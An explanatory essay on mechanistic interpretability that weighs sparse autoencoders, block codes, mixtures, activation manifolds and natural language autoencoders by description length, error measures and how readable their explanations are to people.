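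Besides the weekday circle, Engels and colleagues found ordered circles for the months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. They also asked models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143, and GPT-2 answered 8 and 10. Experiments on the activations of Mistral and Llama gave evidence that both models use the circles for this arithmetic. GPT-2's scores are about what guessing would give, so a network can contain a circle without being able to do arithmetic with it.

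The weekday circle may be a mixture under the strict definition. If the days are seven separate points, as Gupta and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B, a line through any two of them contains 29% of the occurrences and excludes the other five days. Repeatedly removing such pairs reduces the circle to a list of day names. When Bhalla and colleagues moved the same model's activations gradually from the centre for Wednesday to the centre for Thursday, its answer probabilities changed smoothly. This result is compatible with separate points, because it doesn't show that the network uses the positions in between on ordinary text.

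### Bit counts on the same activations

No published study appears to have used description length to compare sums and mixtures on the same language-model activations. Shafran and colleagues compared MFAs with SAEs by interpretability and by their effect on the network. The closest comparison is a figure in which Fel and colleagues plot block codes against MFAs, in their appendix on the synthetic test. They do not state in the caption whether the activations are synthetic or real.

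The MFAs have long descriptions in that figure because the count includes a weight for every region. Keeping only the most probable region shortens the description considerably and hardly changes the reconstruction. The shorter length is the fair one to use for a mixture, because under a mixture model one region produces each activation, so the receiver needs only that region's name and the activation's position inside it.

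A comparison on a real network would need to use the same held-out activations and the same tolerance for both models, and to include the residual and the dictionary in each description length. A simpler first check would be to count the different sets of active blocks that occur in a trained block code. If almost every activation has a unique set, a mixture would need nearly as many regions as there are activations, and its dictionary would be as large as a list of memorised examples.

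## Which errors the description may leave

Holding two decompositions to the same error tolerance makes their bit counts comparable, but the result still depends on how error is measured. Most of the bit counts so far use squared error, which weights errors equally in every direction. A network can be much more sensitive to some directions than to others, so the shortest description within the tolerance may omit the part of an activation that determines the output.

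### A faint direction that decides the answer

The Gaussian formula, ½ log₂(variance/δ), assigns no bits to a direction whose variance is below δ. Suppose an activation varies along two directions. Its value along the strong direction is Gaussian with variance 4. Its value along the faint direction is 0.2 or −0.2 with equal probability, so the variance is 0.04. The network outputs "yes" when the faint value is positive and "no" when it is negative, and its output does not depend on the strong direction.

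| Direction | Variance | Bits at δ = 0.1 | Bits at δ = 0.01 | Bits the answer requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4 | 2.66 | 4.32 | 0 |
| Faint | 0.04 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |

At δ = 0.1, the receiver sets the faint direction to its average value, zero. The reconstruction keeps 96.5% of the variance, but the network's answer is no better than chance. An atom for the faint direction would preserve the answer and add one bit to the message, but the shortest code omits it because the error is within the tolerance without it. Under the smoothed formula that Fel and colleagues use, the faint direction gets 0.24 bits, which is still too few to convey a yes or a no. Tightening δ to 0.01 restores the answer but doubles the message to 5.32 bits, because the sender must also describe the strong direction more precisely.

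Trained networks can show a similar mismatch between variance and importance. In *Representation biases* (2025), a small network learned to output two yes-or-no properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. The final layer computed both outputs in the same way from the layer before it, but in that earlier layer the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. An earlier paper, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), reports that such representations affect the corresponding outputs.

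The tolerance used for DINOv3 is 20% of the average variance per dimension, which is only 0.026% of the total variance in a 768-dimensional space, so a direction with 5% of the variance would still get bits. But a rare concept can fall below the tolerance. A concept that makes up a tenth of an activation's squared length but occurs in only one activation in a thousand has about 0.01% of the total variance. If a dictionary has no atom for this concept and leaves no other error along its direction, the exact formula counts no bits for the loss. The smoothed formula counts 0.23 bits, while sending the concept whenever it occurs would take only about 0.02 bits per activation, so here the smoothing happens to favour the better dictionary, which has an atom for the concept.

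### Measuring an error by its effect

Squared error has the advantage that researchers can calculate it from the activations alone. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) tested how well squared error predicts harm by adding random errors to the output of one component of several language models. The length of an error correlated only weakly with the change in the model's loss. A distance weighted by gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as the activation moves in each direction, strongly predicted the change in output.

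Researchers can instead limit how much the network's loss increases when it runs on the reconstruction, an option that Ayonrinde and colleagues allow. A language model's loss is the cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives the actual next token a high probability.

Researchers often compare the increase in loss with the increase from setting the activation to zero, which can make a substantial error look negligible. In *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary SAE with 64 active atoms raised the loss of a small Llama model by 0.10, which means the typical probability of the right token fell by about 10%. The paper's figures imply that zeroing activations raises the loss by roughly six or seven, so the SAE counts as having "recovered" more than 98% of the loss.

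The loss can also fall. Zeng and colleagues chose a layer for each token and replaced that layer's activation with its reconstruction, which lowered the loss by 0.20 compared with the original activations. However, they chose the layer by how much its activation supports the actual next token, so the procedure requires knowing that token in advance. A tolerance that limits only increases in loss would accept these reconstructions even though they change the model's predictions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence would detect the change because it compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens before and after the substitution, and is zero only if none of them change.

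### Rounding DINOv3's activations

Fel and colleagues based their tolerance on how much error three tasks could withstand. They rounded every number in DINOv3's activations to a multiple of a step size, trying 13 step sizes. They then passed the rounded activations to linear probes, which make predictions from weighted sums of the 768 numbers. The probes had been trained on the original activations and were not retrained.

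The three tasks were classifying photographs, labeling the regions of a scene (segmentation) and estimating the distance to each point in a room (depth). Performance on classification and segmentation hardly changed until R², the share of variance that remained after rounding, fell to about 0.8. Depth estimation needed an R² of about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy. The main comparison of blocks with single directions uses the 0.8 level, so it is too lenient for depth. Fel and colleagues report the same general preference for blocks at their stricter tolerances.

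A stricter tolerance favours the dictionary that reconstructs better. In the earlier example with 16 active blocks of three directions, tightening the tolerance from 20% to 10% adds about 24 bits for the coordinates and 225 for the residual, while the support stays at 148 bits.

This effect has a limit. In the earlier comparison of an SAE with 64 active atoms and a code with 16 active blocks of four, the SAE saved 74 bits on the residual at a 20% tolerance but needed 500 more bits for its support. Tightening the tolerance to 1% raises the saving to 151 bits, and it can never exceed 159. With these figures, no squared-error tolerance would reverse the ranking, though a different measure of error might.

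### Are a dictionary's errors like rounding errors?

Rounding errors in different coordinates are largely unrelated, so they mostly cancel when a probe sums hundreds of coordinates. A dictionary, however, can lose a whole direction. Suppose a probe reads a direction with five times the average variance, or 0.65% of the total. Rounding at an R² of 0.8 leaves an error of about 0.2 times the average variance in each direction, which is 4% of this direction's variance. A dictionary that captures everything except this direction has an R² of 0.993 but leaves the probe no signal.

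Fel and colleagues do not report testing the frozen probes on reconstructions from their dictionaries. Instead, they trained new probes on the dictionaries' codes. These did better than probes on the raw activations for classification and nearly as well for segmentation and depth. But a new probe can adapt to whatever the dictionary preserves, so this doesn't show that the frozen probes would perform well enough on the reconstructions.

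Evidence from GPT-2 suggests that rounding gives too lenient a standard. Wes Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changes the model's predictions much more than a random error of the same length. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) confirmed this for random errors spread evenly over all directions. They also found that random errors mostly along the directions in which activations vary most generally came closer to the effect of the SAE's errors, although the match varied between layers. Rounding errors are more like the evenly spread kind, so repeating the DINOv3 test with errors mostly along the high-variance directions would be a simple way to check the 0.8 level.

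An SAE's errors also follow a pattern. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its length. Larger SAEs mostly have large errors in the same contexts as smaller ones. However, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that moving an activation towards another activation's SAE reconstruction had almost the same effect as moving it towards the other activation itself. Those movements are large, so the result is weaker evidence about the small errors that a tolerance permits.

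### SAEs trained on the output

An end-to-end SAE is trained to preserve the model's predictions, and *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines its objective as the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the reconstruction. Lee and Heimersheim note that these SAEs generally have a high squared error but a low KL divergence. Such an SAE could therefore fail a squared-error tolerance that an ordinary SAE meets and still preserve the output better. However, the individual directions of end-to-end SAEs did not affect GPT-2's output more than those of ordinary SAEs.

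*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) trained SAEs on squared error and added the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens. This reduced the increase in loss by 20–50%. The number of atoms stayed the same, so a bit count based on the dictionary's size and the number of active atoms would hardly change. A correction that acted through only two directions achieved more than half of the benefit, which suggests that a small part of the error caused much of the increase in loss.

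Training on the KL divergence alone tends to increase the squared error, because different activations can lead to the same prediction. Combining the two measures requires choosing how to weight them. Karvonen found that the two measures differed by a factor of 50 to 1,000, depending on the model and layer, and rescaled the KL divergence in every batch to match the squared error. A description length that limited both errors would need a similar choice.

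### Which readouts survive

In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) measures error by what a linear readout can recover from the reconstruction. The method uses ridge regression, which penalises large weights, to fit one readout to the original activations and another to the reconstructions. The error is the difference between their predictions, averaged over many possible targets. Deshpande proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and sparsity but preserve different readouts.

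The calculation also shows what happens to faint directions. Leaving out a direction of strength σ adds σ² to the squared error, but adds

(σ²/(σ² + c))²

to the readout error, where c depends on the ridge penalty and the number of examples. With c = 1, directions with σ² = 100 and σ² = 1 add 0.98 and 0.25. The ratio falls from 100 to about 4, but the stronger direction still comes first. If the description can keep only a fixed number of directions, the faint one displaces the strong one only if researchers give its targets about four times as much weight. They therefore have to decide in advance which readouts matter. In a synthetic test with sparse codes, Deshpande gave extra weight to a chosen set of targets, and their median error fell from 0.1755 to 0.1332 without any observed increase in squared error.

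Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 atoms, about 32 of them active. In each pair, the first SAE minimised only squared error, and the second also minimised the readout error, with all targets weighted equally. The table shows how the second differed from the first.

| Measure | Difference with the readout error added |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.06–0.31% lower |
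| Average readout error | 10.6–11.4% lower |
| KL divergence on ordinary text | 1.0–2.6% lower |
| Accuracy at completing a sentence with the right one of two names | 0.9–2.4 percentage points lower |

Readout error was clearly lower for 67–69% of random targets and clearly higher for 9–10%. In a single pair of SAEs trained on another small model, Pythia-160M, probes restricted to five atoms did slightly worse. The SAEs in each pair have the same width and almost the same number of active atoms, so their description lengths have nearly the same upper bound. Which SAE is better depends on whether the researcher cares about average readouts or about choosing the right name. Deshpande leaves a full bit count to future work.

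### Testing blocks against single directions

No published study appears to have compared the description lengths of blocks and single directions using an error measure other than squared error. Fel and colleagues varied the tolerance but not the error measure. It is therefore unknown whether blocks would keep their advantage if the tolerance applied to the output or to readouts.

An experiment could compare matched dictionaries, such as one with 64 active atoms out of 32,768 and another with 16 active blocks of four out of 8,192. Researchers would round the strengths and coordinates to the precision that the bit count assumes. Otherwise, the reconstruction could include faint coordinates to which the count assigns no bits. They would then substitute the rounded reconstructions into the network and measure the KL divergence, the accuracy of frozen probes and the error of refitted readouts.

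The result would be a curve of bits against error for each dictionary and each measure, rather than a single total, because the formula for the residual applies only to squared error and the KL divergence has no comparably simple formula. The block code's advantage depends on the choice of error unless it takes fewer bits at every error level on all the measures. The experiment should also include dictionaries of both kinds trained on the output, since training on squared error could put one kind at a disadvantage.

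A less demanding first test could reuse the DINOv3 dictionaries. For small errors, the change in a network's output is approximately a weighted squared error. Researchers could calculate the weights from gradients, using the three frozen probes as the output, then rescale the activations by these weights, measure the variances again and apply the same formulas. In the two-direction example, this would assign all the bits to the faint direction and none to the strong one.

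## Whether a shorter description is easier to understand

When two decompositions meet the same tolerance under a suitable error measure, people may still find the one that takes fewer bits harder to understand. This is because description length includes some bits that don't matter to a reader and leaves out some of the work the reader has to do.

### Bits and reading time

When two concepts often occur together, an extra atom for the pair can shorten the message, as in the earlier example of A and B. But if "thunder" and "lightning" already have atoms, a third atom for "thunder and lightning" gives the reader another label to learn and no new concept.

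Precise values can also take up bits without helping a reader who only wants to know whether a concept is present. In the earlier two-direction example, most of the message described a strong direction that had no effect on the network's answer.

Joint codes save bits by encoding atoms together, so people can't read them one atom at a time. A single 148-bit number can specify which 16 of 4,096 blocks are active, but no part of the number refers to any one block, so a computer would have to convert it back into a list of blocks before anyone could read it.

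Naming the parts is the most work for the reader. Labelling 25,000 atoms at five minutes each takes over 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. Yet at 200 bits each, the labels add only 0.005 bits per activation over a billion activations. The sender can spread the dictionary's bits over all the data, but a person has to learn the relevant labels before reading even one message.

Readers also have to keep track of how the parts interact. If each of ten atoms can affect each of ten others in a later layer, there are 100 interactions to check. The activations take the same number of bits to describe whether the network uses all of these interactions or none.

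Finally, a block's axes may be hard to interpret. Rotating them doesn't change the bit count, but a colour block is much easier to understand if its axes are hue and brightness than if each axis mixes the two. Fel and colleagues choose axes by how much the block's contributions vary along them, which orders the axes but doesn't give them a meaning. In SDXL, an image generator, they moved the blocks for hats, men and coffee across a grid of positions. Nearby positions produced similar images, but the grid's axes were not interpretable.

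### Curves, classes and lighting

In other cases, a decomposition with fewer parts is clearly easier to follow. InceptionV1, an image classifier, has neurons that respond to curves at particular orientations. Each neuron covers a narrow range of orientations, and SAE atoms, which are also narrow, fill most of the gaps. Fel and colleagues found a single 16-dimensional block that was active at every orientation.

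They rotated a synthetic curve through 360 degrees and separated the block's response into Fourier modes, which are waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per turn. The first three modes accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The first distinguishes all orientations, the second is unchanged when the curve turns by 180 degrees, and the third is unchanged when it turns by 120 degrees. The second mode may explain why earlier researchers found that some families of curve neurons repeat every 180 degrees.

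Fourier analysis can fit any closed curve, so small higher modes would mean little. To check the original values, Fel and colleagues kept the first mode of the block's input and replaced the rest with random noise of the same overall size. The second and third modes then each carried about 0.04% of the variance, so the original values are not an artefact of the method.

The block is simpler to describe in words, but its code isn't necessarily shorter. Suppose the curve has a fixed strength, each mode traces a circle in its own plane, and the tolerated error is 20% of the block's variance. Eight tiles are enough to give the orientation, and naming one takes 3 bits, whereas the Gaussian formula assigns about 8 bits to the block's coordinates. The block gives the reader one object with a few regular modes instead of a collection of separate detectors, but counting the bits for position doesn't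 measure this benefit.

Fel and colleagues also tested how well single parts of a dictionary detect the object classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each class, they chose the atom or block with the best F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of the class's images that are found. Blocks scored higher than SAE atoms at every sparsity, and the gap grew with block size.

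However, the test gave blocks an advantage. For each class, the researchers used labelled images to fit the direction inside the block that best detected that class. An SAE atom has only one direction, so there was nothing to fit. The same block could also detect several classes along different directions, so a high score doesn't mean a person could say what the block represents. A fairer comparison would give the SAE a small group of atoms and fit their weights in the same way.

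Blocks were also active over more coherent areas of each image. With 64 active parts, activation maps were roughly five times smoother for blocks of four directions than for single atoms. This is partly because the maps show only the length of a block's coordinate vector, which can stay the same from a rabbit's nose to its eyes while the position inside the block changes. Showing only the length also makes the maps easier to read, because one map shows where the face is and the coordinates distinguish its parts.

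In the clearest example, Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models while moving an artificial sun around them. One block varied with the amount of light reaching the object and another with the amount of shadow, whatever the object was. Because the renderer's settings determine the lighting, a reader can check both labels against them.

### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes one computation both with atoms and with a curve. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, uses this computation to predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to count the characters since the last break, compare the count with the width, and determine whether the next word fits.

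Researchers averaged a language model's activations separately for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, which the researchers call the character-count manifold, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variance in the averages. Replacing the part of an activation in those six dimensions with the average for another count changed the model's prediction of a line break.

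The curve bends through six dimensions, which keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without taking up much space. If the counts lay along a straight line, neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart unless the line were very long. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions.

The dictionary describes the same information with ten atoms. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and the ranges widen as the count rises. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. Together the atoms reconstruct the curve closely, with slight kinks.

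The two descriptions differ more in how they explain what the model does with the count. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, compares the count with the line width. In the geometric description, the head rotates one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which signals that the end of the line is near. In the atom description, this step is a table of interactions between count atoms and width atoms, which has 100 entries if there are ten of each.

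Gurnee and colleagues call this extra burden a "complexity tax". They consider the description by atoms true, but say it makes the computation needlessly hard to understand.

A bit count of the activations would barely reflect the added complexity of using atoms instead of the curve. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, storing ten atoms takes 40,960 numbers. Storing the curve as six directions, plus six coordinates for each of 150 points, takes 25,476. At 8 bits per number, the curve saves about 124,000 bits, or 0.0001 bits per activation over a billion activations. The count would include the 100 interactions only if it also covered the computation.

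The geometric description also helped the researchers make a correct prediction. After finding one head that rotates the curve, they inferred that the output's curvature required others, and they found several, each with a different offset. This is better evidence of understanding than the description's neatness.

But the researchers needed the atoms to find the curve. They had first looked for the count directly and made little progress, partly because they did not know that the model tracks the line width separately. The atoms showed them which quantities to look for. Even then, dozens of atoms seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and the researchers could tell them apart only by testing them on synthetic text. They also warn that the geometric approach takes a lot of researcher time and is difficult for concepts that are harder to measure than a character count.

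### One activation, two explanations

People usually explain an activation with an SAE by finding the active atoms, then reading a label for each. *Evaluating Explanations* measures the conciseness of this explanation by the number of bits needed to encode the atoms' strengths, so the labels don't affect the measurement.

Ayonrinde has argued that this procedure is not well defined, because the same activation can have two equally good sets of atoms. Suppose a dictionary contains f₁, f₂ and f₃ = f₂ − αf₁. Then

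f₁ + f₂ = (1 + α)f₁ + f₃.

Both sides use two atoms and give the same activation, so we cannot use sparsity or error to choose between them. The two explanations would be equivalent if the labels were perfect, but in practice they may not be. In an SAE for Google's Gemma 2, Ayonrinde found three atoms that approximately fit this pattern with α = 0.01. The labels on one side were all about symbols, while those on the other included expressions of inability.

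Ayonrinde suggests using description length to choose between the two sides. Suppose the strengths of f₁ follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and f₂ and f₃ need equally many bits. The right-hand side then takes 1.44α more bits than the left. With α = 3, the difference is 4.3 bits, which is a reasonable basis for choosing. With α = 0.01, the difference is 0.014 bits, and f₂ and f₃ point in almost the same direction, so the conflicting labels probably reflect the labelling method more than the decomposition.

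A more basic objection is that an atom may not have a single meaning that a person can state in isolation. A network might use an atom to keep count during an internal procedure, much as a program uses a loop counter. The texts that activate this atom might have nothing obvious in common, and its role would be clear only to someone who understood the procedure. An atom can also look like a narrow detector in the texts that activate it most strongly, yet have a more general role in a particular circuit, such as signalling whether a noun is singular or plural. A short list of active atoms therefore helps readers only to the extent that they know what each atom does in that context.

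### What interpretability scores measure

The automated scores mentioned earlier measure how well a written description of each atom predicts the atom's activity. In SAEBench, a standard set of tests, a language model uses the description to predict which new pieces of text will activate the atom. The score is the share of correct predictions (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, 2025).

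Evidence linking these scores to short codes is indirect, because most comparisons vary the number of active atoms instead of the number of bits at a fixed error. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) found that two common kinds of SAE tended to be less interpretable with 128 active atoms than with 32. A hierarchical SAE, trained to work with any number up to 128, scored almost the same at both. With the same dictionary and precision, 128 atoms take four times as many bits as 32 under the usual bound, so atoms can keep their scores while the code gets much longer. The longer code also reconstructed the activations better, so this result doesn't show what happens at equal error.

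*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combined several SAEs and similarly found that the total number of active atoms was not a reliable guide to how interpretable they were. *CE-Bench* (2025), however, found a negative correlation between interpretability and its measure of sparsity, so it added a sparsity penalty to its score. It then tuned the size of the penalty to agree with existing methods, so the score can't provide independent evidence that sparse codes are easier to understand.

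A network that has learned nothing can also produce high scores, as the earlier comparison with random weights showed. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* therefore recommends adding measures of how abstract a feature is.

These scores are also limited because they rate one atom at a time, while a reader has to combine many labels. Suppose each label is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 65 labels for a GPT-2 activation are right is about 0.1%. With 16 parts, it is 19%. This favors using fewer parts, provided that people can label the larger parts equally well. It does not necessarily favor using fewer bits, because one part can have many coordinates.

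### Concepts that people learn easily

In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning* (2000), the psychologist Jacob Feldman tested whether people learn concepts with short descriptions more easily. He measured the length of a concept's description by counting the mentions of features in the shortest formula that defines it using "and", "or" and "not". Across a large set of concepts, those with longer formulas were generally harder to learn.

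An experiment by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961) is a useful test of whether shorter descriptions are easier to understand. People learned to divide eight objects, which differed in three features such as colour, size and shape, into two groups of four. Of the six basic types of division, the easiest to learn depends on one feature. The next easiest is an "exclusive or" of two features, such as "red or large, but not both". The hardest depends on whether an object has an odd or an even number of three properties, such as being red, large and square.

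Feldman's measure seemed to predict the order of difficulty, but Ronaldo Vigo showed in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts* (2006) that some of the formulas could be shorter, and that with the shorter formulas the measure no longer predicted the order. For example, the rule "large if red, square if not red" defines one of the middle types. Features appear four times in its formula, as they do in the formula for "red or large, but not both", yet people in the original experiment found the second rule easier.

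The result also depends on which operations the language contains. If "exclusive or" is a basic operation, the odd-or-even rule can be written with three mentions of features instead of ten. No rule that uses all three features can be shorter, yet people found this one the hardest, so a concept can have a short description and still be difficult to learn.

In *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (2016), Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman inferred the language from learning data instead of assuming it. They compared sets of basic operations by how well each predicted people's answers as those people learned new rules. The set that predicted best had more logical operations than the minimum needed to express every rule. It included statements about all or some of the objects, but not about all or some properties.

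Researchers could use the same approach to choose codes for activations. They could teach separate groups of people to use atoms, blocks or curves, test how well each group predicts the network's behaviour, and give shorter descriptions to the forms that people learn quickly. This would measure what Gauderis and colleagues call the alignment cost. The experiments on logical rules don't measure it, because a rule about three features is very different from a curve in a 4,096-dimensional space.

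### Text as a code

A more direct approach is to write the code in a language people know. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that does this. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's introduction for general readers, says that the outputs of SAEs "don't speak for themselves" and still need interpreting.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it in fewer than 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is accurate. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

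This code is long compared with the earlier counts. With a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, 500 tokens take up to 7,800 bits. A sender could reduce that substantially by using a language model to predict the text. The receiver also needs the reconstructor, which is itself most of a language model. If the reconstructor is an 8-billion-parameter model cut off two-thirds of the way through, it has roughly 5 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, these add 80 bits per activation when spread over a billion activations. A reconstructor this large can contain much of the information that the text seems to provide.

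Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee readable text. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training the verbalizer on ordinary summaries written by Claude, then penalising it for moving away from that starting point. The penalty compares the new verbalizer with the original one on the same activation and doesn't measure message length, so a long description adds nothing to the penalty if the original verbalizer would have been equally likely to write it.

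The reconstructions appear to depend on the text's meaning, since paraphrasing the text, translating it into French or reordering its points made them only slightly worse. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also used word analogies to find compositional structure in how these systems turn activations into text. Still, the writing got worse during training, and the verbalizer made false claims about the input at a substantial rate throughout. Removing a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were true.

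Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction is the wrong test of an explanation. Successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, but a false description can contain that information too. In an extreme case, if the reconstructor had memorised a list of activations, the description "number 4,182 in the list" would be short, readable and sufficient for reconstruction without explaining the activation.

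*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found a milder version of this in Pythia-160M. It classed 48% of the words in the descriptions as grounded but only 6% as true of the text, so some false words seemed to serve as codes between the two models. Training the language model itself to make its content easier to decode raised the share of true words to 44%, but many grounded words were still false.

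Editing a description and checking how the network's output changes is a stronger test than reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description of a plan to rhyme with "rabbit" into one about a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the network's own activation. The poem then ended with the new rhyme about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments show a causal connection, but point out that this doesn't establish whether the internal state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency to produce a certain output. Any of these could respond to the edit in the same way.

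Descriptions can also become less useful during training even as reconstruction improves. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, followed twelve training runs on Qwen3-8B. All their measures of usefulness improved during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written and which method the model was using to solve a mathematics problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the descriptions replaced details that had little effect on reconstruction with others that helped it more.

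The descriptions were still useful. Qwen3-8B usually identified an author's age group, native language or historical period more accurately from descriptions of a few activations than from the original text. To make the descriptions more truthful, Bazzani and Mossing also rewarded claims that a language model could verify and penalized false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. Doing it only for 50 steps at the end made the claims substantially more accurate, but the descriptions became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had inserted into the activations.
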